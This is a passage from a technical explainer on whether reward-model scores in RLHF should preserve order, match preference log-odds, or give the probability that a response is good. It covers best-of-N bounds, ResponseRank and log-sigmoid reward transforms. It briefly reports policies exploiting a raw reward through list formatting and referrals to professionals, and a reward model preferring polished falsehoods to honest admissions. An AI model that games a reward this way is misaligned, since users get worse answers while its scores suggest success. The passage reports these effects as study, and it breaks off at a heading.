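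A classifier trained to predict whether a response wins a comparison keeps the order of responses to a prompt but distorts the preference probabilities. Suppose half the responses to a prompt are good and half are poor, and annotators prefer a good one to a poor one 90% of the time. Against random opponents, a good response wins 70% of its comparisons (90% against poor ones and 50% against good ones), and a poor response wins 30%. The classifier ranks them correctly, but their log-odds differ by 1.69, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a preference probability of 84% instead of 90%.

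In exchange, the classifier's target is easier to predict, because averaging over opponents removes some of the variation. Sun and colleagues also show why the size of a large score difference is hard to learn. Their error bound for Bradley-Terry score differences has p(1 − p) in the denominator, so it becomes very loose when p is near 0 or 1. Moving a prediction from 50% to 51% changes the score difference by 0.04, but moving it from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.70. A small error in the predicted probability for a lopsided pair therefore causes a large error in the score difference, usually without changing the order.

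The researchers compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two sets of prompts, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They used existing reward models to simulate human annotators and to supply the "true" reward. The simulated annotators made more mistakes on pairs with similar true rewards, and their overall error rates ranged from 5% to 38%. Each newly trained reward model then scored 500 responses to every test prompt, and the researchers recorded the true reward of the response it scored highest.

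With error rates around 30% or higher, which are realistic for human labels, the classifiers generally picked better responses than the Bradley-Terry models. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers did better at the higher error rates even though the labels followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The simulated annotators chose the better response with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$, where Δr is the true gap and β is a constant.

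The researchers also had the simulated annotators compare responses to different prompts. Reward models trained on these comparisons picked better responses, especially when the responses to any one prompt were similar in quality. The improvement may be smaller with human annotators, who may not judge responses to all prompts on a single scale as the simulated annotators did.

All these experiments used best-of-N, partly because 12,000 PPO runs would have taken too much compute. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the results are no evidence that order is enough for training with a KL penalty, where the size of the scores also affects the objective.

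### What the right order guarantees

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, give the view a theorem. They measure success by the win rate, which is the chance that a response y from policy π beats a response y′ from the reference policy, counting ties as half:

$$R(\pi) = P\big(r^*(y) > r^*(y')\big) + \tfrac12\, P\big(r^*(y) = r^*(y')\big)$$

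Here $r^*$ is the true reward. To measure the quality of the reward model, they take two random responses from the reference policy. Let $\phi_r(y,y')$ be 1 if r gives y the higher score, ½ if the scores tie, and 0 otherwise. The pairwise error is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\phi_{\hat r}(y,y') - \phi_{r^*}(y,y')\big|$$

Without ties, this is the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the wrong order. Neither quantity changes under a monotone transformation of the scores.

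Pairwise error differs from one minus test accuracy because test labels are noisy. Models 1, 2 and 3 have an accuracy of 75%, but their pairwise error is zero if the majority of annotators is right about every pair.

Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as it was under the reference policy. If the reward model misorders a share ε of random pairs, it therefore misorders at most a share Nε of pairs in which one response comes from best-of-N. This means the true win rate differs by at most Nε from the win rate measured by the reward model's scores. Without ties, the win rate measured by those scores is N/(N + 1), because the chosen response loses only if its opponent has the highest score among all N + 1 responses.

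With a pairwise error of 1%, best-of-9 therefore wins at least 90% − 9% = 81% of the time, the best guarantee this argument gives for any N. At N = 50 the guarantee falls to 98% − 50% = 48%, below the 50% expected from a single random sample. The pairwise error has to be below one in twelve for any N to guarantee more than 50%. These are worst cases, and real win rates can be much higher.

The main theorem compares best-of-N with any better policy $\pi^*$. Up to a constant factor, best-of-N's win rate falls short of that policy's by at most

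$$N\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}} \;+\; \mathcal{E}_{M}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad M = \frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})}$$

The first term accounts for misordered pairs and grows with N. The second accounts for drawing too few samples and shrinks as N grows. It adds up, over all responses, the amount by which $\pi^*$'s probability exceeds M times the reference policy's probability, so it is large if the better policy, $\pi^*$, often produces responses that the reference policy almost never produces.

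A companion theorem gives a lower bound on the worst-case shortfall of any method that chooses among samples from the reference policy. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor. The bound also applies to methods that use the size of the scores as well as their order, so this result strongly supports the order view. However, the theorems assume nothing about the sizes, so they also cover reward models whose score gaps are meaningless. They do not establish whether a method could win more often by using gaps known to be well calibrated.

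Best-of-N still does worse when N is too large, because it finds more of the responses that the reward model wrongly ranks at the top. Sriraman and Block suggest choosing at random from the top 1/M of the samples instead of always taking the top-ranked one, which also uses only the order of the scores. With a pairwise error of 1% and M = 7, this guarantees a win rate of about 86% for large N, and the guarantee no longer falls as N grows.

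### Why earlier work reached a different verdict

A year earlier, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, had found best-of-N suboptimal. (Adam Block is an author of both papers.) They measured success by the expected true reward of the output, and the reward model's error by the average squared difference between its scores and the true rewards:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y))^2\big]$$

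In the worst case, best-of-N loses reward on the order of $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^{2/3}$ even with the best N, where $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's error, while the best possible method loses only on the order of $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. For an error of 0.001, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper's own method multiplies each response's reference probability by how far its score exceeds a threshold. The size of the scores matters for this method, because doubling them changes what it returns unless the developer also adjusts its settings.

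| | Goal: expected reward | Goal: win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the reward model | Squared error | Pairwise error |
| Effect of doubling all scores on that error | Usually changes it | None |
| Best-of-N with the best N | Suboptimal in general | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Remedy when N is large | Weight responses by score above a threshold | Choose at random from the top share |

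A small error of one kind doesn't guarantee a small error of the other. Multiplying correct scores by a large constant leaves the pairwise error at zero and makes the squared error as large as one likes. Conversely, if many responses are almost equally good, tiny errors in their scores can reverse a large share of pairs while the squared error stays near zero. (Squared error is not a measure of calibration either. Adding 5 to every correct score for a prompt raises it without affecting any preference probability.)

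Which error matters depends on the goal. Suppose the reference policy writes a disastrous response once in 1,000 samples, and the reward model scores it above everything else but orders all other responses correctly. The reward model then misorders only 0.2% of pairs. Best-of-100 sampling returns a disastrous response 9.5% of the time and usually an excellent one otherwise. Its win rate is about 90%, regardless of how bad the disastrous responses are.

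Expected reward depends heavily on how bad the disaster is. Suppose ordinary responses have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the disaster has a reward of −1, best-of-100 raises the average reward from 0.50 to 0.80. If it has a reward of −1,000, best-of-100 lowers the average from about −0.5 to −94. Sriraman and Block prove more generally that if rewards have no upper limit, the loss of expected reward can be arbitrarily large even when the pairwise error is arbitrarily small, whatever method chooses the response.

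They still consider win rate the more natural goal for open-ended tasks. Developers collect comparisons and report win rates, and nobody observes the true reward as a number. For tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, the two goals coincide, because the win rate is 50% plus half the gain in accuracy.

In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues scored every answer as right or wrong. On the GSM8K math problems, they drew 8,192 samples per problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with no selection, while their method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and their method by 12.4%. The results confirm that a large N can do harm when the reward model is weak, but they can't show which goal is better when quality comes in degrees.

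### Repairing the scale afterwards

Even a developer who needs probabilities can leave calibration until last. No increasing function of the scores can correct a wrong order, but temperature scaling can fix a wrong scale with one number. For Model 2, that number is 5, and about 1,000 held-out labels would be enough to estimate it with a standard error of about 0.3.

The argument also applies to any increasing function, not only a single scale factor. If $\hat r = h(r)$ with h increasing, the inverse of h recovers the true rewards from the scores. A developer could estimate this inverse by fitting an increasing function g to held-out comparisons, with $\sigma\big(g(\hat r(x,A)) - g(\hat r(x,B))\big)$ as the predicted probability. Because g acts on each score separately, its outputs are still Bradley-Terry scores.

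But the same function g has to work for every prompt. Suppose Model 3 scores A at 1.099 and B at 0 on every prompt. It orders every pair correctly, but because the scores never change, any g gives the same result for close pairs as for easy ones. A reward model can order the responses to every prompt correctly and still be impossible to calibrate from its scores alone.

### Near-ties and disasters

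One objection to judging reward models only by how they order responses is that accuracy gives the same weight to misranking two nearly equal responses as to ranking a disastrous response above a good one. The reward model that ranked the disastrous response first would get 99.8% of random pairs right, so a test set of 1,000 such pairs would contain only about two that it misranked.

Noisy labels weaken the objection slightly, because ranking a pair wrongly lowers expected accuracy more when annotators agree more. The loss on that pair is 20 percentage points when 60% of annotators agree and 80 points when 90% do. But the loss can never exceed 100 points, so preferring a disastrous response that every annotator rejects counts barely more than preferring one with a harmless flaw that 95% of them reject, which loses 90 points.

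A defender of the order view can reply that the test set is at fault, and that developers should choose or weight its pairs. If half the test pairs contained a disastrous response, the same reward model would get only 50% right. Alternatively, the developer can weight each mistake by the true gap between the two responses:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|r^*(y) - r^*(y')\big| \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\hat r \text{ misorders } y \text{ and } y'\}\Big]$$

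For best-of-2, the weighted error equals the expected reward lost to misranking, because misordering the two samples makes the output worse by the gap between them, and ordering them correctly loses nothing. With a disaster worth −1,000, this loss is about 2, which is large when ordinary responses differ by at most 1. For larger N, random pairs are less suitable because best-of-N chooses among the highest-scoring responses, so the test pairs should come from those responses too.

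With these weights, the reward model still needs only the right order, but the developer needs to know the true gaps, which ordinary comparisons don't supply. Nearly everyone may prefer a correctly spelled answer to a misspelled one and safe medical advice to fatal advice, so the votes look the same although the stakes are very different. Choosing pairs by hand requires only a rough judgement of which mistakes are serious, but it works only for the kinds of disaster the developer thought to include.

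## The view that score differences should match preference frequencies

Two correctly ranked responses may be nearly equal in quality or far apart. A second view is that the difference between their scores matters as well as the order, and that the first score minus the second should equal the true log-odds that the first response is preferred to the second.

This view treats the Bradley-Terry formula as a requirement for the reward model instead of an assumption about annotators, and the requirement is stricter than preference calibration. Model 3, which predicts 75% for every pair, is calibrated, but it does not meet this requirement because annotators prefer A 60% of the time in half the pairs and 90% in the other half.

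Score differences that match preference frequencies carry information that the order of the scores leaves out. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B and 90% prefer A to C. The order of each pair shows only that A is the best of the three. The log-odds are 0.405 and 2.197, so B should score 1.792 above C. This predicts that 86% of annotators prefer B to C, even if nobody has compared them. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives this kind of inference as one reason to learn preference strength. Its other reason is that a choice between a risky action and a safe one depends on how much better the good outcome is.

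### Why Bradley-Terry training aims at the frequencies

The argument starts from the fact that log loss is a proper scoring rule. If a share p of annotators prefer A and the reward model predicts q, the expected loss on one annotator's label is

$$-p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q) \;=\; H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Here H(p) is the expected loss from predicting p itself, which no model can avoid, and the KL divergence is the extra loss from predicting q instead. The extra loss is zero only when q = p, which happens when the score difference equals the log-odds of p.

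When raters prefer one response in a pair 90% of the time, the unavoidable loss is 0.325. Doubling the correct score difference raises the predicted preference to 99% and adds 0.127 to the loss. Halving it lowers the prediction to 75% and adds 0.072. Pairwise accuracy is the same in all three cases.

The argument works only if some set of scores can reproduce the preference frequencies. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 90% of the time, and A to C 80% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two frequencies imply 93% for the third, so no set of scores fits all three. Even with unlimited labels spread equally over the pairs, the best-fitting scores predict 54%, 84% and 86%, each six percentage points off.

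The argument also needs enough labels to reveal the frequencies, and preference datasets usually have one label per pair.

### What happens with one label per pair

If 60% of annotators would prefer the first response in each of 100 pairs, and each pair has one label, a correct model has an average training loss of 0.673. A model flexible enough to memorise the labels can reduce the loss to 0.007 by scoring the response each annotator chose 5 points above the other. A difference of 10 reduces it to 0.00005, and larger differences reduce it further, so no finite difference minimises the loss.

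If new annotators judge the same 100 pairs, they agree with the memorised labels only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The correct model's expected loss is still 0.673, but the expected loss of the model with differences of 5 rises to 2.41. Log loss is still a proper scoring rule here, but each pair's observed frequency is 0% or 100%, so a model that fits every frequency exactly has learned the effects of which annotators happened to label the pairs.

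Kaufmann and colleagues make the same point and explain why the problem is often less severe in reward models. A reward model has to give each response a single score, and neural networks tend to give similar responses similar scores, so the model pools evidence across pairs and cannot easily fit every label. How much this helps depends on the network, the data and the length of training, so the proper-scoring argument does not guarantee calibrated scores in practice.

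### Keeping the differences finite

Developers can limit overconfidence by stopping training early, because the loss flattens quickly as a score difference grows, and very large differences take many passes over the data to develop. They can also penalise large differences directly. For a pair with one label, adding a penalty of 0.05 times the squared difference makes the optimal difference 1.63, which corresponds to a prediction of 84%. The size of the penalty determines that figure, whether annotators would split 60 to 40 or agree unanimously, so developers still need held-out labels to choose the penalty.

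Soft labels address the cause by replacing the single choice with an estimated probability s. The loss for a pair becomes

$$-s \log \sigma(d) - (1-s)\log \sigma(-d)$$

where d is the score difference, and it is lowest when d equals the log-odds of s. This requires several annotators for each pair, and a handful of votes gives only a rough estimate. If 90% of people prefer A, four annotators will all choose A about 66% of the time. The soft label is then 1, and the model can again lower its loss without limit by widening the difference.

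Label smoothing needs no extra annotators. It gives the chosen response in every pair the same target, such as 0.9 instead of 1, so the optimal score difference cannot exceed 2.197. It also distorts the preference frequencies the model learns, turning 90% into 82% and 60% into 58%. Kaufmann and colleagues mention label relaxation as an alternative. It accepts any prediction within a range, so the model can be more confident about easy pairs than hard ones.

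Temperature scaling can correct overconfidence after training, but it can't recover information that the model failed to learn. For the model that memorised 100 labels with differences of 5, the best temperature is about 62, which turns every prediction into 52%. The model is then calibrated on those pairs, but its loss of 0.692 is barely better than the 0.693 from always predicting 50%.

### Why noisy labels lowered the calibration error

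Label smoothing explains the odd result that Shen and colleagues obtained with UltraFeedback, where flipping 30% of the training labels lowered the ECE. Flipping a share ε of the labels changes the preference probabilities exactly as smoothing with a target of 1 − ε does. With ε = 0.3, the new probabilities all lie between 30% and 70%, so a model that learns them produces score differences no larger than 0.85. Consistent with this, Shen and colleagues found that the predictions moved towards 50% as they flipped more labels, across datasets and model sizes.

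A model that memorised every flipped label could still have produced very large score differences. The move towards 50% suggests that these models pooled evidence across similar pairs.

Flipping labels helps only a model that would otherwise be overconfident. In the example with 60% and 90% preferences, a model that learned the flipped labels perfectly would be underconfident, predicting 54% and 66%. Its ECE would be 0.15, which is worse than Model 1's 0 but better than the overconfident Model 2's 0.19, even though both it and Model 2 predict the wrong probability for every pair.

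Shen and colleagues also used confidence as a clue to the quality of the original labels. Confidence fell towards 50% more quickly in models trained on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, than in models trained on some other datasets. The researchers suggest that HH-RLHF contained more noise to begin with.

### Anthropic's preference models

Two years earlier, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had checked their reward models for calibration in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which introduced HH-RLHF. They asked crowdworkers to chat with language models and choose between two responses at each turn. For one dataset, the crowdworkers chose the more helpful response. For another, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response.

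The researchers sorted test pairs by score difference and compared each model's accuracy at each difference with the Bradley-Terry prediction. Reward models trained only on the helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Models trained on both datasets were slightly underconfident: they were right a little more often than their scores predicted. Training on a single label per pair therefore doesn't always produce overconfidence, though these models were typically trained for only one pass over the data, which probably helped.

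Bai and colleagues cared about this because they planned to use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. If the scores are calibrated, a gain in reward predicts how often people will prefer the new policy. A gain of 1 on every response corresponds to a 73% win rate. (The average gain alone is not enough. If half the responses improve by 2 and the rest do not improve, the win rate is 69%.)

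They limited the claim to responses like those in the training data, with scores in the range they had tested. Bai and colleagues also warn that their reward models become less calibrated at higher scores, so a higher reward need not mean a better response. Part of their evidence is that accuracy drops when both responses in a pair score highly. This is weak evidence of miscalibration, because two high-scoring responses usually have similar scores, and a calibrated model would also be less accurate on such pairs.

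The way the data was collected also affects what the probabilities mean. Crowdworkers reported how strongly they preferred a response, but the researchers used these reports only to discard comparisons with the weakest preference. A prediction of 73% therefore describes annotators with at least a moderately clear preference, and the figure for all annotators may be closer to 50%.

### Ranking comparisons by strength

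Kaufmann and colleagues developed ResponseRank to learn preference strength from extra information about each choice, such as how much annotators agree or how quickly they respond. People often decide faster when they have a strong preference.

Raw response times are hard to compare because some people work faster than others. ResponseRank therefore groups comparisons made under similar conditions, for example by the same annotator, and uses only the order of the times within each group. If an annotator took 1.2 seconds to choose between one pair of responses and 2.3 seconds to choose between another, ResponseRank ranks the first preference as stronger but doesn't use the 1.1-second gap to estimate how much stronger.

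Each group becomes a ranking of comparisons from strongest to weakest. Let $s_j$ be the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one in the j-th comparison. The method adds an artificial last item, the anchor, with a fixed strength of 0. It then maximises the probability of the whole ranking under the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings:

$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j} + e^{s_{j+1}} + \dots + e^{s_k} + 1}$$

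The 1 in the denominator is the anchor's term, $e^0$. Ranking every comparison above the anchor pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. Ranking the comparisons against each other pushes stronger preferences towards larger score differences. A group with only one comparison gives exactly the Bradley-Terry loss, so developers can mix in data without a strength signal.

The annotator judges one pair from each half of the earlier example, choosing A both times and answering faster on the pair with the 90% preference. Model 1, with differences of 2.197 and 0.405, gives this ranking a probability of 9/11.5 × 1.5/2.5, or 47%. Model 3, with 1.099 for both, gives it 3/7 × 3/4, or 32%. The response times therefore favour Model 1, the correct model. If the training data contained only the two choices, Model 3 would fit them slightly better, with a probability of 56% against Model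 1's 54%.

However, the rankings do not determine the scale of the scores. Doubling Model 1's scores raises the probability of the same ranking from 47% to 67%, and larger multiples raise it further. If the rankings are perfectly consistent, the score differences can grow without limit. ResponseRank is better suited to learning the relative sizes of score differences than to making them equal log-odds, so a developer who wants calibrated probabilities may still need temperature scaling.

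### Measuring distance without calibration error

To test whether a model has learned preference strength, Kaufmann and colleagues introduce the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC). They draw pairs of items X and X′ at random and correlate the sizes of the true and predicted differences:

$$\text{PDC} = \text{Corr}\big(\,|u(X) - u(X')|,\; |\hat u(X) - \hat u(X')|\,\big)$$

Here $u$ is an item's true utility, a number for how good it is, and $\hat u$ is the model's score. A value of 1 means that the predicted distances increase linearly with the true ones, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship.

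They prefer this measure to calibration error for learning about distances between scores. Calibration error changes when a developer multiplies all the scores by a constant, even though the relative distances stay the same. It also mixes errors in order with errors in distance, and it has no fixed value that indicates a model has learned nothing about distance. In a simulation, they reversed the signs of some differences and shuffled the sizes of others. The PDC stayed at its best value when only the signs were wrong and fell as they shuffled the sizes, while calibration error changed in both cases.

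The same properties make the PDC a poor test of the requirement that differences equal log-odds. If Model 1's scores are the true utilities, both Model 1 and the overconfident Model 2 have a PDC of 1. So does a model that reverses every preference, because the measure ignores signs. Kaufmann and colleagues intend the PDC to supplement accuracy. They ignore the scale because multiplying every utility by the same positive number does not change which policy has the highest expected utility. This reasoning holds for unpenalised reward, but under a KL penalty, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β.

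Real datasets also lack true utilities, so Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley-Terry model on all the data and using its scores to judge models trained on smaller subsets. This assumes that the full-data model has learned the utility differences correctly, which is doubtful when each pair has only one label.

### Results with simulated annotators

Kaufmann and colleagues ran simulations, where the true utilities are known. They generated random items, gave each a utility with a randomly initialised neural network, and simulated both the choices and the response times. Each training set held only 50 comparisons, split into five groups with different response speeds. They repeated every test 100 times.

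One set of simulated annotators always chose the better item. A second followed the Bradley-Terry model. The third followed the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, so larger differences in utility lead to faster decisions. The last two sets erred about 8% of the time.

| Simulated annotators | Bradley-Terry: PDC, accuracy | ResponseRank: PDC, accuracy | ResponseRank with shuffled times: PDC, accuracy |
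|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.53, 77.7% | 0.67, 82.1% | 0.27, 69.0% |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.53, 76.9% | 0.68, 80.8% | 0.26, 67.3% |
| Drift-diffusion | 0.50, 76.3% | 0.56, 77.7% | 0.23, 67.2% |

ResponseRank matched the results of Bradley-Terry training using 61% to 83% as much data. Shuffling the response times left the method well below Bradley-Terry, so misleading strength signals can make results much worse. Putting all the comparisons in one group, regardless of response speed, also left the method below Bradley-Terry.

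With ordinary Bradley-Terry training, the model also learned a good deal about distances. Its PDC was 0.53 even when the annotators never made errors, so that their choices contained no frequencies from which to learn preference strength. The information must have come from fitting one smooth function to all the comparisons. At least in these small datasets, proper scoring does not explain most of what the model learned about strength.

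### Results with language models

Kaufmann and colleagues then trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B on MultiPref, a dataset with four human annotations for each pair of responses. They used one randomly chosen annotation per pair as the label and compared several strength signals. To compute the agreement signal, they counted each clear preference as 1 and each slight one as 0.5, subtracted votes for the other response, and divided the total by four. The table shows averages over 30 runs, each with three passes over the training data unless noted.

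| Strength signal | Score on RewardBench 2 | Accuracy on MultiPref test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% | 70.9% |
| None (Bradley-Terry, two passes) | 51.1% | 74.2% |
| Random rankings | 47.7% | 72.2% |
| Response time | 47.2% | 72.4% |
| Stated strength (slight or clear) | 53.2% | 73.9% |
| Agreement among annotators | 55.6% | 75.4%, using half the data |

Agreement gave the best results, and with it ResponseRank matched the final Bradley-Terry score on RewardBench 2 with about 30% fewer pairs. But each agreement score uses four human annotations, so 70% of the pairs require 2.8 times as many annotations as labeling every pair once.

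A fairer comparison gives Bradley-Terry the same information as ResponseRank. Kaufmann and colleagues converted the agreement scores into soft labels, which raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.5 percentage points and could easily be due to chance. Soft labels based on the four annotators' average opinion lowered the score by 0.4 points. ResponseRank's gain of 3.0 points therefore seems to come from how it uses the information. But these benchmarks test whether the model picks the right response, so soft labels may have improved the predicted probabilities without raising the scores much.

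Response time did no better than random rankings. The recorded times included the minutes annotators spent rating other qualities and writing justifications. They also depended on reading, and the typical correlation between an annotator's times and text length was 0.47. The times' correlation with agreement was only −0.08.

Kaufmann and colleagues also used ResponseRank to train policies on four simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot walk. Without added noise, the ResponseRank policies ended with higher average rewards than the Bradley-Terry policies on three of the four tasks. With five runs per setting, many of the differences were within the margin of error. The strength signals also came from the true rewards, not from people.

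### When a pair is hard to judge

The main objection to this view is that the frequency of a choice depends on how hard the responses are to judge as well as on how strongly people care about the difference. (A 60% preference can also come from two groups with firm but opposite views.) Suppose the probability of choosing A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta u}{\tau}\right)$$

where Δu is how much better A is and τ is the difficulty of the comparison. The log-odds equal Δu/τ. If Δu is 2, annotators choose A 88% of the time when τ is 1 but only 62% of the time when τ is 4. Perfect training on the second pair would give a score difference of 0.5, a quarter of the difference for the first, although the better response is better by the same amount.

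Bai and colleagues encountered this kind of problem. They told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web addresses. In a separate test the researchers wrote, the reward model scored a polished but subtly wrong explanation of US presidential elections much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. The researchers note that the text was unlike the training data, which may partly explain the result.

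A defender can reply that the score difference is only supposed to predict choices. If every pair is equally difficult to compare, difficulty changes only the overall scale of the score differences, which remain proportional to Δu. Where difficulty varies, a small difference on a hard pair reasonably reflects weak evidence, since labels from people who can't tell the responses apart are little evidence of which is better. With more time or expertise, people would find the comparison easier, and the frequency would move closer to what they would choose if they understood both responses.

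This reply justifies the scores as predictions, but accepting it means dropping the claim that they measure how much better one response is. ResponseRank does not restore that claim, because its signals, annotator agreement and response time, have the same weakness. Agreement is itself a frequency of choices, and people take longer over hard comparisons even when one response is much better. Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response comes closer to measuring strength separately from frequency, but an annotator who overlooks the error in a proof will not report a strong preference for the correct version.

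## The view that a score should be the probability that a response is good

Preference frequencies describe pairs, but many decisions concern one response on its own. A developer may want an assistant to decline a question if its best answer is probably wrong, to keep only good responses in a training set, or to draw more samples if none of the first few is good enough. A third view is therefore that a reward score should give the probability that the response is good, which means that the reward model should have absolute calibration. (The score can also be the logarithm or the log-odds of this probability, since a developer can convert either back.)

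Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to a user, a wrong one is worth −4, and declining to answer is worth 0. Answering with probability p of being correct is worth p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above 80%. A developer who knows only that an answer is the best of ten can't tell whether its p is above 80%.

### How the Bradley-Terry model fits in

Under one set of assumptions, the Bradley-Terry formula follows from this view. Suppose every response is either good or bad, and that response A is good with probability $p_A$ and response B, independently, with probability $p_B$. The chance that only A is good is $p_A(1-p_B)$, and the chance that only B is good is $p_B(1-p_A)$. If exactly one of them is good, the chance that it is A is

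$$\frac{p_A(1-p_B)}{p_A(1-p_B)+p_B(1-p_A)} = \sigma\big(\text{logit}\,p_A - \text{logit}\,p_B\big)$$

where logit p is another name for the log-odds of p. To get the right-hand side, divide the top and bottom of the fraction by $p_A(1-p_B)$. This leaves 1 divided by 1 plus the ratio of B's odds to A's odds, which is the logistic function of the difference in log-odds.

So if annotators always pick the good response, and every pair in the data has exactly one good response, the log-odds of being good are a correct set of Bradley-Terry scores. If the data also include pairs of two good or two bad responses, annotators choose between them at random, which shrinks the score differences, as in the earlier example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6.

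### What pairs cannot reveal

Even under these assumptions, comparisons leave the level of the scores open. Consider two prompts with two responses each.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that A is good | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Probability that B is good | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Difference in log-odds | 0.747 | 0.747 |
| Preference for A if exactly one is good | 68% | 68% |
| Both good | 85.5% | 0.5% |
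| Exactly one good | 14% | 14% |
| Both bad | 0.5% | 85.5% |

An assistant should probably answer prompt 1 and decline prompt 2, but comparisons give the same result for both. Subtracting 5.14 from both log-odds for prompt 1 gives the log-odds for prompt 2, and a Bradley-Terry model can shift all its scores for a prompt by the same amount without changing the preferences it predicts.

Recording ties doesn't help, because 86% of judgements are ties on each prompt. Annotators would have to report whether the tied responses were both good or both bad.

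Comparisons between responses to different prompts, like those Sun and colleagues simulated, would help more. They put the prompts on a common scale and leave only one unknown constant for the whole model, which a modest number of good-or-bad labels could determine. This works only if people can consistently compare responses as different as a poem and a tax calculation.

### Conditioning on "good"

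The best argument for this view comes from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, define the goal of training as a policy that produces the reference policy's responses conditional on their being good. Bayes' rule gives this policy as

$$P(y \mid x, \text{good}) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,P(\text{good} \mid x,y)}{P(\text{good} \mid x)}$$

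If r = log P(good | x, y) and β = 1, the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ in the solution to the KL-penalised objective is P(good | x, y), so the two formulas are identical. The total Z(x) is the probability that the reference policy writes a good response to x.

This gives the weight β a meaning it usually lacks, since setting β = 1 conditions the reference policy on success. With β = ½, the formula uses P(good)², the probability that two annotators judging independently would both call the response good.

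Suppose the reference policy can write only three responses to a prompt.

| Response | Reference policy | P(good) | Policy with β = 1 | Policy with β = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.9 | 73% | 84% |
| B | 30% | 0.5 | 24% | 16% |
| C | 20% | 0.1 | 3% | 0.4% |

If P(good) is the share of annotators who approve, the average approval rate rises from 62% under the reference policy to 78% with β = 1 and 83% with β = ½. Conditioning on "good" therefore does not make every response good, and a developer may reasonably set β lower to raise the rate. So the argument shows which reward produces the conditioned policy, but not that this policy is the best one to deploy.

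The logarithm of a probability is also at most 0, so with β = 1 no response can become more than 1/Z(x) times as likely, which is 1.6 times in this example. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a reward model that wrongly gives a response a log-odds score of 10 multiplies its weight by about 22,000.

The level of the scores for a prompt matters because converting log-odds into log P(good) depends on it, even though shifting all the rewards for a prompt by the same amount does not change the optimal policy. For the two prompts above, using the log-odds as rewards would multiply the odds of A against B by 2.11 in both cases. Conditioning on "good" multiplies them by 0.95/0.90, or 1.06, on the first prompt and by 0.10/0.05, or 2, on the second. The factor is smaller on the first prompt because both responses are almost certainly good, so there is little reason to favour either. The developer cannot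 determine which factor to use from comparisons alone.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

If annotators label single responses as good or bad, a model trained with log loss learns the log-odds of being good, and log σ(r) converts its score into log P(good). Wang and colleagues warn against applying this function directly to Bradley-Terry scores, whose zero point is arbitrary. They first choose a reference response $y_{\text{ref}}$ for each prompt and call a response good if an annotator would prefer it to that one. The Bradley-Terry formula then supplies the probability, and the reward becomes

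$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The new reward rises almost one for one with the old score when that score is well below the reference response's, and levels off above it. Raising the old score from 3 points below the reference to the reference's level adds 2.36 to the reward, while raising it another 3 points adds only 0.64.

In the paper's example, one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With raw Bradley-Terry scores and β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the slightly better response relative to the other by about 10. With the transformed reward, it multiplies them by 1.01. The researchers doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart. If it can't, the factor of 10 mostly amplifies noise.

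They tested the method with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The reference for harmlessness was a canned refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the estimated 85th percentile of the scores of the reference policy's responses. At every distance from the reference policy, the transformed reward produced policies with higher win rates than the raw reward, whether the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data or a prompted language model. The policies also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional, both of which the raw reward had encouraged.

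Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as expected from the theory. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference score did worse than using the raw reward, which fits the warning about the arbitrary zero point. But the experiment does not show that the probability interpretation was responsible for the gains, because another function that flattens above a sensible reference might have done as well.

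A percentile is a useful reference for training, but an assistant can't use the resulting probability to decide when to decline. About 15% of the reference policy's responses score above its 85th percentile, even on a prompt where all of them are wrong.

### Good in every respect

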